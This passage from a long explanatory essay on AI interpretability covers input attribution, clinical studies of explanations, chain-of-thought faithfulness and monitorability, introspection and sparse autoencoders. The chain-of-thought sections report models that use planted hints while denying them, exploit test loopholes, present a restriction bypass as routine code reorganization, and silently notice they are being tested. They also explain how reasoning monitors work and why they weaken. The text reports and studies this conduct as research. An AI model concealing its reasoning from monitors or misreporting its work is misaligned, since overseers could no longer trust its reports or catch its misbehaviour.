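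A model with one input shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the input is debt, the estimated risk at Anna's level of debt is 11%, and the average over all applicants is 6%. Completeness then requires a score of 5 percentage points. The score is the same whether the estimated risk rises or falls with debt around Anna's level. With more inputs, someone could likewise make Anna's scores take any chosen value by changing how the model treats people very different from her, without changing how it treats people like her.

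This result covers the worst case, and the methods may work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and checked the scores against the networks' responses. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance almost everywhere. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method did much better than chance on images. The image tests examined single pixels, so they are weaker evidence against heatmaps that mark whole regions.

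Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. They give a formula for the chance of detecting that an output depends on one input:

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here n is the number of runs, δ is how far the input may move, ε is the smallest change in output worth detecting, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. If δ is 0.05, ε is 0.01 and L is 1, five runs give a 92% chance. If ten inputs can change together, a similar guarantee takes roughly 20,000 runs. Anna's bank directly tested what its network would do if one fact changed, so the theorem does not undermine the bank's answer.

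*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are strongly correlated. The proof relies on the Rashomon effect. Suppose salary and rent rise and fall together, so that equally good networks can rely mainly on either one. A faithful ranking has to put salary first for some of these networks and rent first for others. Retraining the network on the same data could then switch the main reason given for refusing Anna, so the ranking is not stable. A lender could avoid this by reporting the two as tied, but then the ranking would be incomplete.

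### Do explanations help people notice errors?

An imperfect explanation could still be useful if it helped people see when a model was wrong. In an encouraging early experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course.

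| | Before seeing explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The effect is large, but the fault was glaring and the students knew what such faults look like.

Larger studies have been less encouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested 1,626 people, who judged beer and book reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test. Earlier studies had often used models far more accurate than their participants, so anything that made people agree with the model improved their results. To avoid this, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the model and people were about equally accurate.

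On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw LIME highlights for the predicted answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations by human experts did not significantly improve the results either. Overall, explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was correct. The partial exception was book reviews, where most of the model's mistakes were obvious to people and explanations helped somewhat when it was wrong.

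Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, are more hopeful and ask when people will make the effort to use an explanation to check a model's answer. The two experiments above suggest that this depends a great deal on how easy the check is. Anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf, but a doctor shown a highlighted patch of lung still has to judge whether the model's answer is right.

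In a randomized trial published in 2023, doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed real cases of respiratory failure from X-rays and other information. The 457 participants worked at hospitals in 13 US states, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). They were right about 73% of the time without help. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 if it came with heatmaps.

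The researchers also used models they had deliberately biased, such as one that predicted pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. These models lowered participants' accuracy by 11.3 points. The heatmaps highlighted bones instead of lungs, which should have been a clear warning, but they did not help participants recover the lost accuracy.

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found 51 studies, done by late 2025, that tested explanations on medical images with clinicians. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's mistakes. Explanations protected clinicians in two of these, made things worse in two, and had no effect or a mixed one in the other two. In both studies where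 they helped, the researchers had designed the explanations to discourage blind agreement, for example by presenting arguments for competing diagnoses. In one of the studies where they did not help, clinicians followed the model in 86% of the cases where the researchers had deliberately made it wrong.

The review also counts 23 of 34 studies as showing better decisions, but this probably overstates what explanations achieve. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time without help, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad explanation. Most of the gain came from the prediction, and the further gain from SmoothGrad was not statistically significant. Most of the 51 studies in the review were also small, with a median of ten clinicians.

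### Finding bugs and bad data

Explanations have a better record when developers use them to look for faults before anyone relies on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of test posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

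LIME's explanations suggested that the classifier was using these words as a shortcut, and a test on web pages about the two subjects confirmed it. The classifier was right on only 57.3% of the pages. A version without many of the misleading words scored lower on the original test, at 88.6%, but reached 69.0% on the web pages. People with no training in machine learning could also improve the classifier by marking words to remove.

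Medicine has similar cases. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many variables. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong sign that a patient would soon die, so the predictions could go wrong if visiting habits changed. DeGrave and colleagues found the Covid-19 shortcuts partly with saliency maps, and the mathematicians who studied knots began with similar scores.

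*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) recommends treating explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. For the wolf classifier, a developer could paste snow behind the huskies and see whether the answers change. If they do, the developer knows that snow affects the classifier, whether or not LIME is reliable in general. Developers benefit more from explanations than doctors do, partly because they can compare hundreds of cases and run experiments like this one, while a doctor usually has one patient, one heatmap and little time.

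### What survives for large language models

These methods are harder to apply to language models. A score explains a single number, but a language model writes a long answer one piece at a time, so the user has to choose a number to explain, such as the probability that the next word is "refuse". A 1,000-word prompt also has too many subsets to try, and many would be gibberish. Words interact strongly too, as "not" and "guilty" do, and Shapley values hide these interactions. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't directly cover inputs that are either present or absent, but the three models with identical Shapley values show that the same problem arises for such inputs.

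Researchers have also become more worried about explanations that look convincing but mean nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which scientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparent signs of brain activity. The paper collects evidence that saliency maps and several methods for studying a network's internals can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends that researchers also run every method on a randomized network, report the uncertainty, and test the explanation against specific alternatives.

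The most dependable method is again to change the input and see how the output changes. Deleting whole passages works better than deleting single words. If each passage is either kept or deleted, a prompt with ten passages has only 1,024 versions, few enough to try them all. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan in 90 of 100 runs, but in only 40 of 100 after someone deletes a paragraph about the applicant's nationality. If deleting other paragraphs of the same length makes little difference, the recommendation depended on that paragraph, and the experiment is good evidence of discrimination.

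## Is a model's written reasoning an explanation of its answer?

The reasoning that a language model writes before its answer is useful evidence about how it reached that answer, but it is incomplete and may leave out the factor that decided it. The reasoning is most informative when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing. The strongest models of 2026 can do more without writing than earlier ones, so their reasoning tends to be less informative.

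### Why writing helps a model answer

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It passes the text so far through all its layers to choose the next token, adds that token to the end, and repeats. Models solve hard problems much better if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (*Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, 2026). Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought. During training, the model tries many of them, and the training strengthens whatever led to answers that scored well.

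*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the writing helps. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, in which information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to the first layer only as a written token. Since the number of layers is fixed, the network can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write something down. If a network can do five such steps per token, and a problem takes 20 steps that each depend on the one before, the network must write at least three intermediate results before it can give the answer.

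A chain of thought can therefore be part of the computation, unlike the game-playing commentary in Lipton's survey, which a separate system produced by imitating human players. But the chain in this example might show only three of the 19 intermediate results, and not how the network got from one to the next. The model also receives the original question as input for every token it writes, so a detail in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Ordinary training does not correct this, because it rewards good answers rather than accurate descriptions of how the model found them.

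Meaningless extra text can even improve a model's answers. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of fairly easy competition math problems right when it had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. It got 51% right when the experimenter put filler such as "1 2 3" before the answer. The filler let the network do more computation, but it didn't show how the network solved the problems. Models released before 2024 had gained nothing from filler.

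### Planting a hint

The standard test of whether written reasoning is faithful resembles the experiment of deleting a paragraph from a loan application, except that researchers add something to the prompt:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favors a different answer, such as a remark that the user thinks it is B.
3. If the model switches to B, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

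The score is the share of switches that the model acknowledges:

faithfulness = (switches to the hinted answer that mention the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

If a model switches its answer on 120 questions after seeing a hint, and its reasoning mentions the hint on 36 of them, it scores 30%. But models also vary their answers by chance. If 20 of the switches would have happened without the hint, and the reasoning in those 20 does not mention it, then the hint caused 100 switches and the model acknowledged it in 36 of them, or 36%.

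Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for modern language models in 2023. When they added text suggesting a particular answer, the models' answers shifted significantly, but their written reasoning didn't mention the added text. The models instead argued for the suggested answer, a behavior that *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes as rationalizing.

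Those models had no special training in reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that later researchers tested three models that had it, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, and found them substantially more faithful than comparable models without such training. But the researchers used only one set of questions and one kind of hint, which relied on the model's tendency to agree with the user. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* reports other tests in which reasoning models used a hint and still wrote "I don't see any hints in this question". Korbak and colleagues also cite a 2025 Anthropic study of reasoning models as evidence that chains of thought are incomplete.

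*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A student who glimpses a neighbor's answer may then work through the problem properly to check it, and the written working would be genuine but incomplete. However, the glimpse is the most important part of explaining why the student changed from A to B. A model that routinely repeated everything in its prompt would score highly because it mentioned every hint, but a reader still couldn't tell which details had affected its answer.

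Hints are also artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. One sign of it is when a model contradicts itself. For instance, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question is reversed, with a different plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and something other than the facts about the rivers is probably producing the "yes". Reasoning models also did this, though less often than other models.

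### Changing the reasoning instead of the question

Researchers can also test a chain of thought by altering it. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, they concluded that the model had probably not relied on the reasoning, so there was little reason to expect it to be faithful. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell in larger models.

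*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) challenged that reading. A large model may be able to answer an easy question without any written reasoning, in which case damaging the reasoning won't change the answer. The test then measures how easy the question is for the model as much as how accurately the text reflects the way the model reached its answer. The same model might depend heavily on its written steps on a harder question.

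### A useful but fragile way to oversee models

Korbak and colleagues based their case for reading chains of thought on this difference between easy and hard problems. Their paper was a joint statement from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organizations. They wanted developers to have a second AI system, called a monitor, read models' reasoning and flag signs of intended misbehavior. They called a model *monitorable* to the extent that this works.

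In their account, a model may reason in writing because it has to or because it tends to. If a task needs a long sequence of steps, some of the reasoning must pass through the text. On easier tasks, a model may write its reasoning out of habit, which a change in training could end. They expected many of the most serious harms to require planning, and therefore written reasoning, but acknowledged that some dangerous actions may not require it.

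Reading a model's written reasoning can help catch misbehavior. Models that exploited a flaw in a test or manipulated data often wrote openly that they were doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Monitors that could read this reasoning caught more misbehavior than monitors that saw only the models' actions. But even when a model must write out reasoning to do a task, the text may contain only some of the relevant reasoning, and people can understand it mainly because models learned to write from human text. A harmless-looking chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, especially on an easy task.

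Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity fragile because ordinary development could destroy it. More training that rewards only results might make the text less like readable English. Rewarding reasoning that looks good might improve its appearance without making it accurate. New designs might let models do long reasoning internally. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider going back to an earlier version if monitorability fell during training.

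### Models that write less of their reasoning

By late 2026, two leading developers had reported that this evidence was weakening. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

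OpenAI had each model perform tasks and then asked a monitor about what it had done. Some tests planted a hint or a similar change and asked whether it had influenced the answer. Others asked which steps the model had taken to solve a problem, or whether its output had some property that the researchers could check, such as exploiting a loophole in a coding task. The score depends on how often the monitor detects the behavior when it is present and how often it correctly reports that it is absent. OpenAI calls the score g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of the two rates:

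g-mean² = (true positive rate) × (true negative rate)

A monitor that detects 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the innocent cases.

| What the monitor could read | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was longer |
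| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything the model wrote and did | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the fall came because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought that often omitted the evidence the monitor needed. It also left them empty or nearly empty more often. In three of the test settings, the gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length. For both models, monitors generally did better when the reasoning was longer, and monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions. These results fit the view that written reasoning is more informative when a model has to reason more in writing, although length is only a rough sign that the model needed the text.

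In a few settings, the wording of Astra's reasoning was also less revealing. When Astra got around a restriction in a coding task, it often described the workaround as ordinary reorganization of the code, while Sol wrote more explicitly that it was bypassing the restriction. In one set of health questions, a planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers to those questions acknowledged the change more often than Sol's did, so the reasoning was not always the best place to look for signs of its influence. *Lie to Me* reports that other researchers have found the opposite pattern, in which the reasoning may be more faithful than the visible output. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also examines differences between reasoning and visible output in reasoning models with public weights.

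Some of the differences between Astra and Sol came from faults in the tests. In one setting, Sol's lower score on actions was mainly due to two cases in which its long reasoning confused the monitor. OpenAI did not count Astra's advantage there as a real improvement.

OpenAI's launch announcement cites tests that explicitly asked Astra to evade monitoring as evidence of the decline. The system card shows that monitorability also fell in the tests described above, which did not ask for evasion. The announcement adds that Astra still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, which supports Korbak and colleagues' argument for now. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to check models' behavior beyond reading their reasoning.

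### Will written reasoning become less informative still?

Ordinary progress may continue to reduce how much models need to write. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models which predict text better also do more without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ )

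pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. Developers work hard to lower perplexity because lower perplexity generally goes with a more capable model. If draganover is right, lowering it also reduces the need for written reasoning, even if nobody intends it.

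A change of design could have the same effect. Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps (Slashdot, *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*, 2026). Such a technique weakens the argument about the fixed number of layers. In the earlier example, a network that could do 20 steps before writing a token would not need to write down any intermediate results.

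Developers may be able to make models' reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models specifically for this worked in several settings, including for models whose monitorability had already declined, and links the gains to more faithful reasoning. It describes three kinds of failure: the reasoning omits the relevant information, includes it in a form others can't easily understand, or is clear but misjudged by the monitor. All three occurred in OpenAI's tests, but near-empty chains of reasoning are the hardest to deal with because even a better monitor can't recover information that isn't in the text. It is uncertain whether the gains will survive further training or improvements in what models can do without writing.

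### Can models report their own internal states?

Asking a model about something its chain of thought left out only produces more text, which may repeat what people usually write about thinking. To check the model's answers, researchers must already know something about its internal state.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) solved this problem by putting a known concept into the network. The researchers found a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations while it was working:

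a ← a + s · v

Here a is the list of activations at one layer, v is the pattern for the concept, and s sets the pattern's strength. The researchers told the model that they might inject a "thought" in this way and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes correctly reported an injection and named the concept. Some other models did too, but less often.

Naming the injected concept is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than noticing that there was an injection at all. Strengthening the pattern for "ocean" makes the model more likely to write about oceans whatever the question, so the word could turn up without any self-knowledge. Noticing the injection is harder to explain this way, because a pattern for "ocean" has no obvious connection with the word "yes". In the capital-letters example, Opus 4.1 also reported an injected thought immediately, so it could not have worked this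 out by reading its own strange text.

The experiments also need control trials, which have no injection, because a model that always answered "yes" would appear to detect every injection. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the prompt tells the model that half the trials are controls. The researchers used another language model to judge separately whether the model had detected an injection and whether it had also identified the right concept. If a model reported a thought in 30 of 100 injection trials and in 30 of 100 controls, its reports would not be evidence that it could detect injections, even though some of them were correct.

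Even a correct report can contain invented details. Opus 4.1 described the injected concept as "overly intense" and as standing out unnaturally, which the researchers think may be embellishment that their prompt encouraged. So a model can correctly report that something is there but describe it wrongly, and readers can't tell from the wording which parts are accurate.

The researchers could grade these reports because they had planted the concept themselves. When a model explains an ordinary answer, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance, so checking the model's explanation requires evidence from outside the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, obtained some of this evidence by translating activations into words. They found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently recognized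 that it was being tested but had not written this down.

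## Do the parts inside a network have meanings people can read?

One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Chris Olah and colleagues described it in 2020, and it became the standard example of a *polysemantic* neuron, one that seems to respond to several unrelated things. Someone who sees only that this neuron is active can't tell whether the photograph shows a cat or a car. If most neurons are like this, people can't understand a large network by studying one neuron at a time.

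Many researchers concluded that most neurons were like this and spent several years building tools to untangle them. In October 2026 Cammarata, one of Olah's co-authors, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that these researchers had misread the evidence. Studies published since then support part of his case. Most neurons in recent language models probably respond strongly in situations that people can describe in a few words, although the exact share depends on how researchers count. But a large model uses so many neurons at once that a list of these descriptions would not explain its answers.

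### Storing more features than neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as the presence of a cat) than it has neurons, so unrelated features share neurons.

A small example has three features and two neurons. Each feature gets a pair of numbers, and the three pairs point in directions 120 degrees apart:

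feature 1 = (1, 0)
feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87)
feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a feature is present, the network adds its pair to the activations of the two neurons. A later layer checks for a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that feature's pair and adding the results. When only one feature is present, this check gives 1 for that feature and −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, for each of the other two. These false readings are negative, so a ReLU turns them into zero.

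| Features present | Activations | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The overlap does no harm when only one feature is present. Two features together weaken each other by half, and all three cancel out, so the arrangement works only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more will coincide in about 3 inputs out of 10,000. If each is present in half of inputs, two or more will coincide half the time. Researchers trained tiny networks on artificial data and found that the networks overlapped rare features, but stored only the most important ones when features were common.

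Neither neuron in the example has a single meaning. The first, for instance, has an activation of −0.5 for both feature 2 and feature 3. Larger networks have much more room for this kind of storage. Lists of 1,000 numbers can represent at most 1,000 directions that are all exactly perpendicular to each other, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular and so interfere only a little.

The cat-and-car neuron is compatible with superposition but doesn't prove it, because other arrangements would also produce polysemantic neurons, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose two neurons store two features, as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and the network has stored no more features than it has neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review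 of the field, therefore still treats superposition in language models as a hypothesis.

### Untangling activations with a second network

If features do overlap, researchers need a way to recover them without knowing in advance what they are. The main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Researchers build and use one as follows:

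1. Run the model on a large amount of text and save the list of activations, x, at one layer for every token.
2. Convert x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁).
3. Try to rebuild the original activations from those strengths, x̂ = W₂f + b₂.
4. Adjust the weights and biases by gradient descent to reduce the loss

   ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |fᵢ|

5. Look at the texts on which each feature is strongest, and give it a name.

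The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The second part is a sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many features are used at once. The penalty matters because many combinations of features can rebuild the same activations. In the three-feature example, (1, 0) can be rebuilt exactly from feature 1 at strength 1, or from feature 1 at strength 2 plus the other two at strength 1 each. The penalty is λ for the first combination and 4λ for the second, so training favors the first, which is simpler.

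The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If a single feature is present at strength a, and the autoencoder has already found its direction, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, where f is the autoencoder's estimate of a. This loss is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder estimates a feature of strength 1 as 0.9 and sets anything weaker than 0.1 to zero. Later designs use other penalties partly to avoid this.

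In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and extracted millions of features. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) summarizes this and similar work as finding features for abstract and multilingual concepts that did not correspond to particular words. The best-known feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to photographs of it. When the researchers turned this feature up very high, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is stronger evidence than a list of matching texts, because it shows that the feature affected what the model wrote.

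But the extracted features left out a great deal. Researchers can measure how much by replacing a layer's activations with those rebuilt from the features, then running the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that, even with the best autoencoders of the time, this usually made a model about as good at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He argued that published figures hid this because they treated all increases in loss alike. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because loss becomes harder to reduce as it falls.

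Leo Gao, who had worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, basically agreed with Bushnaq. Gao proposed a second standard, that people should be able to state necessary and sufficient conditions for a feature to be active. A feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" would fail if it were also active for other bridges, or inactive for some mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Google DeepMind's practical test

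Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so researchers cannot check an autoencoder's output directly. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried an indirect test. They reasoned that if autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, those concepts should help with a task people already care about.

They chose the task of detecting users who want help with something harmful. Some requests came with jailbreaks, which are text designed to trick a model into complying. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to count the words in an alarming sentence. The team trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected a classifier built from a few meaningful features to do better on the new examples because it would have fewer ways to fit accidental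 patterns.

The standard method for comparison was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations that researchers train on labeled examples. The probe won easily:

| What the classifier could use | Result |
|---|---|
| All the activations (linear probe) | Nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of example |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training examples |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good on familiar kinds of example, distinctly worse on new ones |
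| All the activations as the autoencoder rebuilt them | Significantly worse than the ordinary probe on new kinds |

The last row suggests that the autoencoder lost information about harmful intent. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also cited failures in other groups' tests, and decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

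The team did find one use for the features, which revealed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences before the main comparison. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results at this kind of data cleaning with simpler methods.

In a discussion of the DeepMind results, the researcher Sam Marks objected that they gave little evidence about whether autoencoders find a model's concepts. He argued that even a perfect list of concepts might not help a classifier that may use only a few of them. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that he would have been satisfied if the autoencoders had come a close second. The large gap suggested to him that the right concept was missing, either because the autoencoder had failed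 to find it or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent. Another reader pointed out that the model's concept might differ slightly from the labelers', in which case an autoencoder could describe the model correctly and still lose to a probe trained on the labels.

Marks is right that the test cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but it is good evidence about usefulness. The probe took little work and needed no list of features, so anyone who wants to justify the extra work of an autoencoder has to name a task on which the autoencoder does better.

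### The argument that the neurons were readable all along

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks most of what researchers were trying to untangle was not tangled. In his essay, he returns to InceptionV1, the network that provided much of the support for the idea of superposition.

Cammarata now believes that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He also reinterprets a connection that he and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. But Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published example.

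Cammarata's most direct evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but added design improvements that engineers have since made for other reasons, and he reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks covered broader categories, so that one neuron responded to many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. Under superposition, one would instead expect small networks to squeeze unrelated features together.

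If these results hold up, superposition was not the main cause of the confusing neurons in InceptionV1. However, the results come from an informal essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, and they concern one family of image networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* examined AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 computer-vision contest. It found that single neurons gave a less complete and less understandable picture of the network than principal components, the directions along which its activations varied most. AlexNet predates the design improvements that Cammarata credits, so both findings may be correct.

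Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by what he calls *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron acquires new uses that grow out of its old ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

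Superposition puts things together in a neuron only because they don't interfere with each other. Many other groupings would have worked as well, so people can't work out a neuron's other functions from knowing one of them. But with recursive generalization, each addition has a reason that people may be able to find.

But people are also good at inventing reasons. Almost any two things have something in common, so a person who expects a link between cats and cars will probably find one. Cammarata can answer this objection for "do it yourself", because researchers can save copies of a network during training and watch each use appear in turn. For a neuron that nobody has watched, a fair test would be to mix real sets of inputs with random ones and check whether people who don't know which is which find links more often in the real sets.

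### What "90% of neuron poles" means

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The ReLU neurons described at the start never have a negative activation, but most recent language models use a different kind, which multiplies two weighted sums of its input x:

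a = SiLU(u · x) × (v · x)

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, and u and v are lists of learned weights. The neuron then multiplies its activation a, which can be positive or negative, by a fixed list of numbers w. It adds the result to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. A positive activation adds a multiple of w and a negative one subtracts it, so the two signs can have quite different effects.

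Counting poles makes neurons look simpler than counting whole neurons would. Suppose a model has 1,000 neurons, and 1,800 of their 2,000 poles have one main job. The other 200 poles could belong to 100 to 200 neurons, so 800 to 900 neurons have one main job at each pole. Even these neurons may have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign. Counting poles is a sensible way to describe how such neurons work, but it is a looser standard than requiring each neuron to have only one job.

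The result also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. It seems to have one job if researchers look only at strong activations, but if they include the weak ones, they must decide whether steam engines are part of that job. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against treating the number as precise. When he looked more closely at small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

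He contrasts the 90% with a 2023 study he started at OpenAI. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the study used GPT-4 to write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. By the study's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. The newer estimate involves a different model, better tools and a different question, so the two figures don't show that neurons became 50 times more readable. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each change contributes to the difference. Scoring GPT-2's neurons by the 2026 method would help to separate their effects.

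### Tests on language models

Other researchers had returned to neurons before Cammarata. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as autoencoder features do. They used the neuron-based description to trace how a model computes particular answers. Researchers had turned to autoencoders partly to get a description with few active parts, so the result weakened one practical reason for training them.

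In November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which neurons belong to many groups called experts and each token passes through only a few experts. For each token, they kept the strongest activations in the chosen experts and set the weakest 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

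A 2.9% rise in loss is small but not negligible. A starting loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, raising the perplexity (the model's uncertainty about the next token) from 7.4 to 7.8. Bushnaq's warning also applies, since a small increase in a strong model's loss can undo a lot of training. The result still shows that most weak activations in these experts matter little to the model's predictions, which partly justifies judging neurons by their strong activations, as Cammarata did.

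Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each one. They then tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Another model used them to tell passages on which a neuron fires from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
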